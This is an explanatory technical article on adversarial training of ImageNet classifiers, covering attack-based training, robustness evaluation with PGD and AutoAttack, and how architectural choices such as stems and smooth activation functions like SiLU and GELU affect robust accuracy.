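# How network architecture affects adversarial training of ImageNet classifiers

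## What is adversarial training on ImageNet, and which parts of the network can be changed?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Researchers most often compare classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. Most networks process each picture as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier that labels these pictures well can still mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice, if somebody chose the changes to fool it. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. The standard defence is adversarial training, which consists of generating adversarial examples against the network's current weights throughout training and training the network to classify them correctly.

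Early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet had limited success. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines, making each adversarial example with a single gradient computation. The network classified 74.0% of pictures correctly when a single-step attack changed each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the attack took several smaller steps within the same limit, accuracy fell to 7.5%. They also tried training on the multi-step attack, but it didn't help.

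### The objective and the threat model

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the problem in the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, D the data distribution and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may make. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step changes the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed.

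Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks as the input varies. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures. The search ended on many different peaks of nearly the same height, so an ordinary search gets close to the highest loss that gradients can find. This evidence comes from two datasets of tiny images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), and for ImageNet the conclusion is more of a working assumption.

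The set S, together with the way of measuring its size, is the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as all valid images within a distance ε of the original. Three distances matter on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. The usual radius is 4/255, so each colour channel of each pixel may move by at most 4 steps out of 255.
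- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual test radius is 2.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, with a usual test radius of 75.

These sets overlap only partly. A 224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. If an ℓ∞ attacker changes every value by the full 4/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 6 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360, far outside the other two limits. An ℓ1 attacker can change 75 values from black to full brightness, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore need not carry over to the others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists a ResNet-50, trained by other researchers against ℓ∞ perturbations only, that classifies 33.2% of pictures correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, 18.9% under ℓ2 and 3.8% under ℓ1. Most ImageNet studies train against ℓ∞ perturbations alone and, if they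 consider ℓ2 and ℓ1 at all, use them to test robustness to attacks not used in training.

### One training step, with one attack step and with three

The cheapest version of the method attacks with a single gradient step from a random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set it out as an algorithm. For one picture, with a limit of 4 (in units of 1/255), it runs like this:

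1. Draw a random starting change between −4 and +4 for every value in the picture.
2. Run the changed picture forward through the network to get the loss, then run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by 4 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the total change to the range from −4 to +4. A value that started at +2 goes to +6 and comes back to +4 if its gradient is positive; if the gradient is negative it ends at −2.
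4. Run the resulting picture forward and backward once more, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

That makes two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training, so an epoch (one pass over the training set) takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) measured a smaller slowdown of about 1.5 times in *Smooth Adversarial Training*.

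With three attack steps, the trainer repeats the second and third items of the list three times with a smaller step before updating the weights. For example, with a step size of 2 and gradients that are positive, positive and negative, a value that starts at +1 moves to 3, then to 5, which is clipped to 4, and then to 2. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projected" refers to the clipping. Each training picture now takes four pairs of forward and backward passes per epoch, three for the attack and one for the weight update, and n attack steps require n + 1 pairs. Singh and colleagues use this count to compare whole training runs. Per picture, 110 epochs with one attack step take 220 pairs, 50 epochs with two steps take 150, and 300 epochs with three steps take 1,200.

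One-step training can fail completely without the random start. Wong and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. A network trained on one-step examples from a zero start scored 0% against a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. A random start raised the score to 44%, and a slightly longer step (10/255) raised it to 46%, but doubling the step to 16/255 returned it to 0%. They call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to handle one-step examples but remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

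The outer step computes the weight gradient at the perturbed picture, treating the perturbation as fixed even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at the exact worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In practice, the perturbation is only approximately the worst, and architectures with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) or max pooling have points where the derivative jumps. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway because the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

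### What a robust accuracy figure reports

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs them, and it depends heavily on the attack. PGD-n accuracy is robust accuracy against n steps of PGD. Xie and colleagues use PGD-200 with a step size of 1/255. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses PGD-10 for quick comparisons of single components.

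A PGD figure can flatter a network. Croce and Hein trace the problem to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the network is extremely confident. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that does not change when all the network's scores grow by a common factor, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
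- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, also for nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

Each run of a gradient-based attack has 100 iterations. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack is included partly to guard against gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead the attacker and make the network look more robust than it is.

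Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ImageNet model whose developers had reported 33.38% robust accuracy at 4/255, and measured 27.6%. On their own, the four attacks left 31.0%, 27.7%, 28.4% and 46.8%, in the order listed. The gradient-free search was by far the weakest on this model, and the second attack alone came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack result. The drop of almost six percentage points, with the weights unchanged, is as large as many of the gains researchers claim for new components. Comparing a PGD-10 figure from one paper with an AutoAttack figure from another therefore cannot show which network is more robust.

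Papers also differ in their test pictures. Croce and Hein used 1,000 validation pictures, Singh and colleagues use the 5,000 selected by RobustBench (a public leaderboard of robust models), and Peng and colleagues use the full validation set of 50,000. With 5,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two networks tested on the same pictures share part of that error, but a half-point gap between them is still weak evidence that one is better.

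### The parts of a network

Before 2020 most researchers thought that size was the only architectural property that mattered for robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had found that adding two blocks to their Inception network raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 74.0% to 75.7%. Mądry and colleagues reported that very small networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every input, and they widened their CIFAR-10 network tenfold. In 2020 Xie and colleagues described the common belief that other architectural elements would matter little, and disputed it with experiments on the activation function. A 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial Training*, lists activation functions, normalisation layers, dropout and depth among the components that strongly influence the result.

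Most of the ImageNet evidence comes from three families of networks. ResNet-50 is the older standard convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network that borrows from transformers, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. They are close enough in size to compare. The parameter and FLOP counts below come from Singh and colleagues. FLOPs here are the arithmetic operations in one forward pass on one image.

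| Part | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | What experiments vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then max pooling with stride 2 | one 4×4 convolution with stride 4 | one 16×16 convolution with stride 16 | patchify or convolutional stem |
| Layout of the body | four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks | four stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks | 12 identical blocks | depth against width |
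| Grid of positions | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 | 14×14 throughout (196 tokens) | patch size, input resolution |
| Mixing between positions | 3×3 convolutions | 7×7 convolutions, one channel at a time | self-attention | convolution or attention |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU | GELU | smooth or not |
| Normalisation | batch | layer | layer | type of normalisation |
| Classifier | one linear layer | one linear layer | one linear layer | usually nothing |
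| Parameters | 25.0 million | 28.6 million | 22.1 million | equal or near-equal |
| FLOPs | 4.1 billion | 4.5 billion | 4.6 billion | equal or near-equal |

The stem is the first part of the network, and it shrinks the image before the main blocks. It uses a convolution, which slides a small window of weights over the image. The stride is how far the window moves at each step. In ResNet-50, the first convolution's window is 7 pixels wide and moves by 2, so neighboring windows overlap. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S use a patchify stem, where the window moves by its full width and so cuts the image into separate tiles. ConvNeXt-T turns each 4×4-pixel tile into a vector of 96 numbers, called channels, and ViT-S turns each 16×16-pixel tile into a vector of 384 numbers, called a token.

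The body does most of the computing. Each block transforms its input and adds the result to an unchanged copy of that input. In ResNet-50, a block is a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, and another 1×1 convolution that restores the channels. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the channels, so the 3×3 convolutions have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the four stages. ConvNeXt-T follows the same plan with 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels, but it has a larger share of its blocks in the third stage and mixes positions separately within each channel.

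ViT-S has no stages and keeps a grid of 196 positions with 384 channels from the first block to the last. Positions exchange information through self-attention, in which each token takes a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. Singh and colleagues also train an intermediate design, the isotropic ConvNeXt (22.3 million parameters, 4.3 billion FLOPs), which keeps the ViT's uniform layout but replaces attention with convolutions. Comparisons with it help to separate the effects of layout and attention.

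The blocks of all three contain two small components, an activation function and a normalisation layer. The activation function acts on each number separately and makes the network nonlinear. ReLU has a kink at zero, whereas GELU has a similar shape but is smooth, meaning its first derivative is continuous. The normalisation layer rescales the numbers to keep training stable. Batch normalisation computes its scale for each channel over a whole batch of pictures, and layer normalisation computes it within a single picture. The network condenses its final grid into one vector, and a linear layer turns that vector into 1,000 class scores.

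Some experiments also add parts that none of the three has by default. The best known is the squeeze-and-excitation block, a form of channel attention that computes one weight per channel from the whole grid and multiplies the channel by that weight.

### Why CIFAR-10 results do not settle the question

Most early research on robust architectures used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. CIFAR-10 allows a more thorough attack during training. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the ImageNet models that Singh and colleagues compare were trained with one, two or three steps at 4/255.

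The difference is due to the amount of computation required. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in 6 minutes, but their ImageNet model took 12 hours with a perturbation limit of only 2/255, and the fastest earlier report was 50 hours. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 NVIDIA A100 GPU-hours and still left out architectures they would have liked to include. Their tables give a single figure for each configuration, with no spread over repeated runs.

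ImageNet pictures are also large enough to allow a choice of stem. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a stem with 16-pixel tiles would reduce each one to four tokens. When Singh and colleagues moved their ConvNeXt models to CIFAR, they had to reduce the strides in the stem and the first downsampling layer from 2 to 1. Networks for CIFAR-10 typically have three stages, while ImageNet networks have four, so rules about depth and width do not transfer directly. Some findings also reverse between the datasets. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a plain squeeze-and-excitation block hurt robustness on CIFAR-10, but they found that it helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

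### What a fair comparison holds equal

If network A reaches 48% robust accuracy and network B reaches 44%, we can credit the gap to A's design only if the two match in parameters, FLOPs, training epochs, attack steps, initial weights and data augmentation (random distortions of the training images). Each of these can change the result as much as an architectural change does, and usually more.

The simplest change is to the network's size. Singh and colleagues trained three sizes of ConvNeXt for 50 epochs with two attack steps and otherwise very similar settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T, 52.3% for ConvNeXt-S (50 million parameters) and 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Parameter count alone is an incomplete measure of size, because some changes add proportionally far more computation than weights. For example, Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem for ViT-S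 increases its parameters by 3.3% and its FLOPs by 8.1%.

The training recipe matters even more. Singh and colleagues trained the same two unmodified networks under four recipes, each adding one change to the previous one. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 |
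| + initial weights from ordinary training on ImageNet | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| + 300 epochs in place of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 |

With no change to their layers, ConvNeXt-T gains 11.5 points and ViT-S gains 12.2. The gap between them ranges from 2.5 to 7.3 points depending on the recipe, because heavy augmentation helps ConvNeXt-T immediately but barely helps ViT-S until training is longer. ConvNeXt-T is ahead in every row, so the ranking is fairly safe, but the size of its lead doesn't depend on the architecture alone. Published results for ViT-S from four different groups range from 36.6% to 44.0% on the same 22.1-million-parameter network.

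The number of attack steps has a smaller effect, at least between one and two. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem for 50 epochs and got 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two.

Public weights usually exist only for standard network designs, so a network with a new stem would start at a disadvantage. To reduce this, Singh and colleagues loaded the public weights into the unchanged layers, gave the new stem random weights, and trained the whole network on clean images for 50 to 100 epochs before any adversarial training. The modified networks were then about 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the originals, so if anything they still had a slight disadvantage.

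Training every network with the same recipe isolates the effect of architecture only for that recipe, which may suit one network much better than another. Peng and colleagues apply a single training method to every candidate and keep the size near ResNet-50's, which they put at about 26 million parameters. Singh and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, for a ConvNeXt-T and a ViT-S that both had convolutional stems. At their default of 0.05, the ConvNeXt led by 47.5% to 44.0%. At 0.5, the ConvNeXt fell to 27.5% and the ViT to 37.2%, so a comparison at that setting alone would have favored the ViT.

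The training recipe can also affect which option looks best for a single component. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares activation functions in residual networks. ReLU beat the smooth functions in most cases under a baseline recipe, but smooth functions, especially SiLU, did better under a more advanced one.

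## How much do smooth activation functions raise robust accuracy?

Xie and colleagues raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% by replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function, which doesn't change the parameter count. Later ImageNet experiments gave a gain a little over a third as large. On CIFAR-10, smooth activation functions have raised robust accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others, sometimes within a single paper.

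### The functions and their slopes

An activation function acts on one number at a time, so a curve describes it completely. In the forward pass, each unit outputs the height of the curve at its input. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by the slope at that input.

In the table below, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution, and α is a positive constant.

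| Function | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x > 0 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + exp(x)) | σ(x) |
| Parametric Softplus | (1/α) ln(1 + exp(αx)) | σ(αx) |
| SiLU | x σ(x) | σ(x) + x σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) |
| GELU | x Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x φ(x) |
| SmoothReLU | x − (1/α) ln(αx + 1) for x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | αx/(1 + αx) for x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| ELU | x for x ≥ 0, otherwise α(exp(x) − 1) | 1 for x ≥ 0, otherwise α exp(x) |
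| CELU | x for x ≥ 0, otherwise α(exp(x/α) − 1) | 1 for x ≥ 0, otherwise exp(x/α) |

If a unit's input is +0.1 for a picture and −0.1 for a slightly perturbed copy, ReLU's slope drops from 1 to 0, so the unit passes back the whole gradient for the original and none for the copy. The slope drops only from 0.73 to 0.27 for Parametric Softplus with α = 10, from 0.58 to 0.42 for GELU, and from 0.55 to 0.45 for SiLU.

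The functions also differ in their outputs for negative inputs. ReLU and SmoothReLU output exactly zero, and Softplus outputs a small positive number. SiLU and GELU dip below zero and then return towards it as the input becomes more negative (SiLU's minimum is about −0.28). ELU and CELU level off at −α. A gain from SiLU could therefore come from its negative outputs rather than its smoothness.

### ResNet-50 with one attack step

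Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with a one-step attack, using 4/255 for both the perturbation limit and the step size. They kept the standard ResNet recipe, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no other regularisation, and varied only the activation function. They then attacked the ImageNet validation set with PGD-200.

Xie and colleagues measured 33.0% robust accuracy under PGD with ReLU. The smooth functions they tested all scored higher, from 38.7% for parametric Softplus with α = 10 to 42.3% for SiLU, with plain Softplus and GELU in between. Clean accuracy changed little, from 68.8% with ReLU to 69.7% with SiLU. AutoAttack would probably lower all the robust accuracy figures. Xie and colleagues give one figure per function with no spread over repeated runs, but even the smallest gain, 5.7 points, is many times larger than the run-to-run variation that other researchers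 report for this network.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* uses SmoothReLU to check whether the gain comes from negative outputs. Like ReLU, SmoothReLU gives zero for every negative input, but for positive inputs its slope climbs gradually from 0 towards 1. A learnable parameter α, with one value per layer, controls how fast the slope climbs. It starts at 400 because a small value would make the gradients vanish early in training. At 400 the slope reaches one half at an input of 0.0025, so the curve is initially almost the same as ReLU. SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust accuracy and 69.4% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 7.3 points above ReLU's, compared with 9.3 points for SiLU, so most of SiLU's gain must come from something other than negative outputs. The remaining two points could come from SiLU's shape below zero or from any other difference between the curves.

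ELU and CELU both level off at −α, but CELU is smooth for every α, while ELU is smooth only when α = 1. At that value they are the same function, which scored 41.1% (41.4% also appears in the paper's text). For any other α, ELU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from α to 1. CELU avoids the kink by stretching the exponential so that the slope is 1 on both sides of zero.

As α went from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, ELU's loss in robust accuracy grew from 0.3 to 2.0, 3.7, 6.2 and 7.9 points, leaving it at 33.2%, almost exactly ReLU's score. CELU's accuracy never changed by more than 0.5 points. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a kink does harm, but it isn't quite conclusive, because ELU with α = 2 also has a slope of 2 just below zero, so it amplifies gradients there as well as making them jump. An α below 1 would have kept the kink and capped the slope at 1, but Xie and colleagues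 tried only values from 1 to 2.

SiLU also improves robust accuracy in larger networks, again measured with PGD-200 at 4/255. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups.

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-50, 4 times wider | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 with 380-pixel input | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
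| ResNet-152, 3 times deeper | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-152, wider, deeper and with 380-pixel input | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a one-line change, gives ResNet-50 higher robust accuracy than a ReLU network three times as deep. The gain is smaller for networks that are already more robust with ReLU, and in the largest network it is about half the gain in ResNet-50.

### A smaller gain under fast adversarial training

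Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023, also on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, training with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues and testing with PGD-10. Three of their activation functions have learnable parameters. PReLU learns the slope for negative inputs, and PSiLU and PSSiLU (parametric SiLU and parametric shifted SiLU) add learnable parameters to SiLU.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
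|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.1% | 30.6% | 12.6% |
| GELU | 57.5% | 33.1% | 14.8% |
| SiLU | 58.2% | 34.1% | 14.7% |
| PReLU | 55.8% | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| PSiLU | 56.4% | 33.8% | 15.4% |
| PSSiLU | 57.4% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

At 4/255, SiLU adds 3.5 points and GELU 2.5. Peng and colleagues added SiLU as the last of several changes to a ResNet-50, and it raised PGD-10 accuracy from 36.4% to 39.7%. They trained that network three times and evaluated each copy three times, and the standard deviation was under 0.3 points. A gain of about three points is therefore reliable for this recipe.

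The different attacks can't explain much of the gap between this 3.5-point gain and the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues found. Their SiLU network scored 43.7% under PGD-10 and 42.3% under PGD-200, a difference of 1.4 points. For their gain to be only 3.5 points under PGD-10, their ReLU network would have had to score about 40% under that attack and seven points lower under PGD-200.

Training is the more likely cause. Peng and colleagues chose a quick recipe so they could compare many networks, which left their ReLU baseline with a clean accuracy of 56.1%, almost 13 points below that of Xie and colleagues. A network with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to preserve under attack.

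The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is a rough measure of how much accuracy survives the attack. For SiLU, the ratio is 61% in the longer training of Xie and colleagues and 59% in the fast recipe. For ReLU, it is 48% in the longer training and 55% in the fast recipe. The two papers therefore differ mostly in their ReLU results.

Xie and colleagues also doubled the training of the ReLU network to 200 epochs. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8, even though the training loss went down. So part of SiLU's 9.3-point gain over ReLU may exist because long training with one-step attacks damages the ReLU network but not the SiLU one. Neither group trained both functions under both schedules, which would have settled the question.

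Both ImageNet comparisons also use a one-step attack in training. Peng and colleagues later trained with stronger multi-step attacks, but in those experiments they compared an unmodified ResNet with one that had all their changes, so how much SiLU contributed is unknown.

Adding learnable parameters to the activation function helped little. PReLU, which still has a kink, matched ReLU. PSiLU came within 0.3 points of SiLU's robust accuracy at 4/255 and beat it at 8/255, but lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues recommend the plain functions for their consistency and simplicity, though simplicity is the stronger reason. They also cite CIFAR-10 work in which PSiLU and PSSiLU beat plain SiLU in a wide residual network but lost to it in ResNet-18.

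### Fewer activation layers per block

Transformers use one activation layer in each block's feed-forward part, while ResNet-50 uses three per block. ConvNeXt follows the transformer design, and cutting the number from three to one raised its clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy would rise too. There are six ways to remove one or two of a block's three ReLUs.

All six designs with fewer ReLUs lowered PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255. Accuracy averaged 29.0% for blocks with two ReLUs and 24.8% for blocks with one, compared with 30.6% for the original. The position of the removed ReLUs mattered as much as the number. Removing only the first lowered accuracy by 0.25 points, which is hardly distinguishable from noise, while removing only the last lowered it by 3.5 points. The worst design kept only the first ReLU and fell to 22.2%.

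The same designs also lost up to 11.8 points of clean accuracy. Two convolutions with no activation between them compute a linear function that a single convolution could compute, so the block loses some of its capacity to fit both clean and perturbed images. These experiments all used ReLU inside ResNet-50's block. ConvNeXt-T has one GELU per block and does well under adversarial training, so the finding doesn't extend to every design.

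### The disagreement on CIFAR-10

The first contrary evidence came from Xie and colleagues themselves, who trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, with SmoothReLU in the same range. But SiLU and ELU, two of their best functions on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. These networks were underfitting, with training error 4.1 points higher than ReLU's for SiLU and 10.6 points higher for ELU. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 training to its settings and left the search for better settings to later work.

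Training with a stronger attack did not reproduce the ImageNet pattern on CIFAR-10. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network of 36 million parameters with ten attack steps, and kept the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images peaked. SiLU's robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher than ReLU's, and 1.13 points higher with 500,000 unlabelled images added to the training set. Ten repeats of the ReLU baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the gain is probably real, but it is small. The ranking of the other functions changed when the extra images were added, as one would expect if the differences among them were mostly noise. Gowal and colleagues concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice".

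*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* tested three values of weight decay with ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU, and the best value differed between functions. The smooth functions worked well only when weight decay did not apply to the learned scale and shift parameters in the batch normalisation layers.

They then compared the functions, each with its best weight decay, over a range of network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. ReLU won most cases under a baseline recipe of 100 epochs. The smooth functions came out ahead under a more advanced recipe with 400 epochs, larger batches and averaged weights, which the researchers tried only on CIFAR-10. The researchers kept ReLU in the block they recommended.

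Peng and colleagues reply that exempting the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay is the correct implementation, and that smooth functions help when this is done. That answers only half of the objection, since ReLU won most of the baseline comparisons even after the researchers had tuned weight decay for each function. Peng and colleagues also report gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but from networks with several changes at once.

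Smooth functions may be so sensitive to weight decay because their shape depends on the scale of their inputs. If every input to a ReLU shrinks by a factor c, the output shrinks by c and the curve keeps its shape. But SiLU(cx) = c · x σ(cx), so shrinking the inputs to a SiLU also replaces its curve with a flatter one, x σ(cx), which approaches a straight line as c goes to zero. Batch normalisation's learned scale sets the size of those inputs, and weight decay pulls the scale towards zero. Too much decay on the scales would therefore push a SiLU network towards a linear one and make it underfit, and Xie and colleagues did see underfitting on CIFAR-10. This is an inference from the algebra, and none of these experiments measured the scales.

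### Curvature and robust overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that the activation function's curvature, rather than its smoothness, is the important property for robust overfitting. They define curvature as the largest value of the activation's second derivative. Robust overfitting occurs when accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on perturbed test images falls.

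Their argument starts with a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀ a(W₁x), where a is the activation function. The matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x) = W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(a''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A larger a″ tends to make this matrix larger. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, c the margin by which the network gets a picture right, and g the gradient of f at that picture. If a second-order approximation holds nearby, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision is at least

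$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

When the margin and gradient norm are both 1, this bound is close to 1 for ν near zero, 0.62 for ν = 2 and 0.39 for ν = 8. Singla and colleagues offer it as intuition and do not claim to prove that lower curvature always means more robustness.

To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten attack steps at 8/255, and tested it against a 20-step PGD attack with five restarts. They added two smooth functions, LiSHT (x tanh x) and Mish (x tanh(ln(1 + exp(x)))). The curvatures in the table are calculated from the formulas, and all the accuracies are measured under attack.

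| Activation | Curvature | Training set, end of training | Test set, end of training | Test set, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | undefined at the kink | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Among the smooth functions, lower curvature goes with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, from 45 points for LiSHT down to 7 for SiLU. But nearly all of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy. Test accuracy at the end of training is almost the same for ReLU, GELU, Mish and SiLU, and if training stops at the best moment, ReLU leads SiLU by 1.7 points. LiSHT is also an odd comparison for ReLU because x tanh x is symmetric and behaves like |x|, so its poor score may have little to do with curvature.

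On CIFAR-100, SiLU's advantage over ReLU depended on when training stopped. At the end of training, SiLU scored 24.3% and ReLU 18.8%, but with early stopping they scored 25.8% and 25.9%. We would expect this pattern if SiLU's advantage in long ImageNet runs came partly from reducing overfitting, although one-step training on ImageNet is a different setting, so the evidence doesn't carry over directly.

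Singla and colleagues also varied curvature within one family of activation functions, x σ(βx), which is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased the curvature twentyfold. It also raised robust training accuracy from 47.0% to 89.2% and robust test accuracy at the end of training from 45.2% to 50.6%. The function with the highest curvature was the most robust in the family, and with early stopping it beat ReLU by 0.33 points. Low curvature acts here as a regulariser, and on CIFAR-10 too much regularisation made the network worse.

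They ran the same test on LeakyReLU, which is not smooth. It passes positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant k, so its slope jumps by 1 − k at zero. The gap between training and test accuracy was 33 points with k = 0 (ordinary ReLU) and 4 points with k = 0.5, so a function can reduce robust overfitting without being smooth. Test accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 49.6% for every k from 0 to 0.5, so narrowing the gap again added almost no robustness.

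SiLU's lead over ReLU narrowed in larger networks. When Singla and colleagues compared wide residual networks at the end of training, a SiLU network of width 4 matched a ReLU network of width 15, but at the largest widths ReLU caught up with SiLU's best result. They concluded that low-curvature functions may not be useful in very wide networks. In the ImageNet runs of Xie and colleagues, ReLU closed part of the gap, but SiLU still led by 4.9 points at the largest size they compared.

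## Why does gradient quality matter more in adversarial training than in standard training?

Standard training uses gradients only to update the weights, but adversarial training also uses them to generate the training images. Both calculations depend on the slope of every activation function, so a misleading slope can produce a weak training example and also distort the weight update. Xie and colleagues argue that ReLU's kink weakens adversarial training in this way, and they tested its effects on image generation and weight updates separately. Their results support the argument, but the effects they measured account for less than half of the gain from SiLU.

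### One unit near zero

Suppose a unit's input is −0.05 for one picture and +0.05 for a slightly perturbed copy. The table compares ReLU with Parametric Softplus at α = 10.

| Input | ReLU output | ReLU slope | Softplus output | Softplus slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.097 | 0.62 |

Suppose a weight of 10 connects the unit to a pixel of brightness 0.5, and the gradient that reaches the unit in the backward pass is 1, meaning the loss rises as fast as the unit's output. The unit then contributes 10 times the activation function's slope to the pixel's gradient, and the weight's gradient is 0.5 times the slope. With ReLU, both are zero when the unit's input is −0.05 and jump to 10 and 0.5 when it is +0.05. With Softplus, the contribution to the pixel's gradient rises from 3.8 to 6.2, and the weight's gradient from 0.19 to 0.31.

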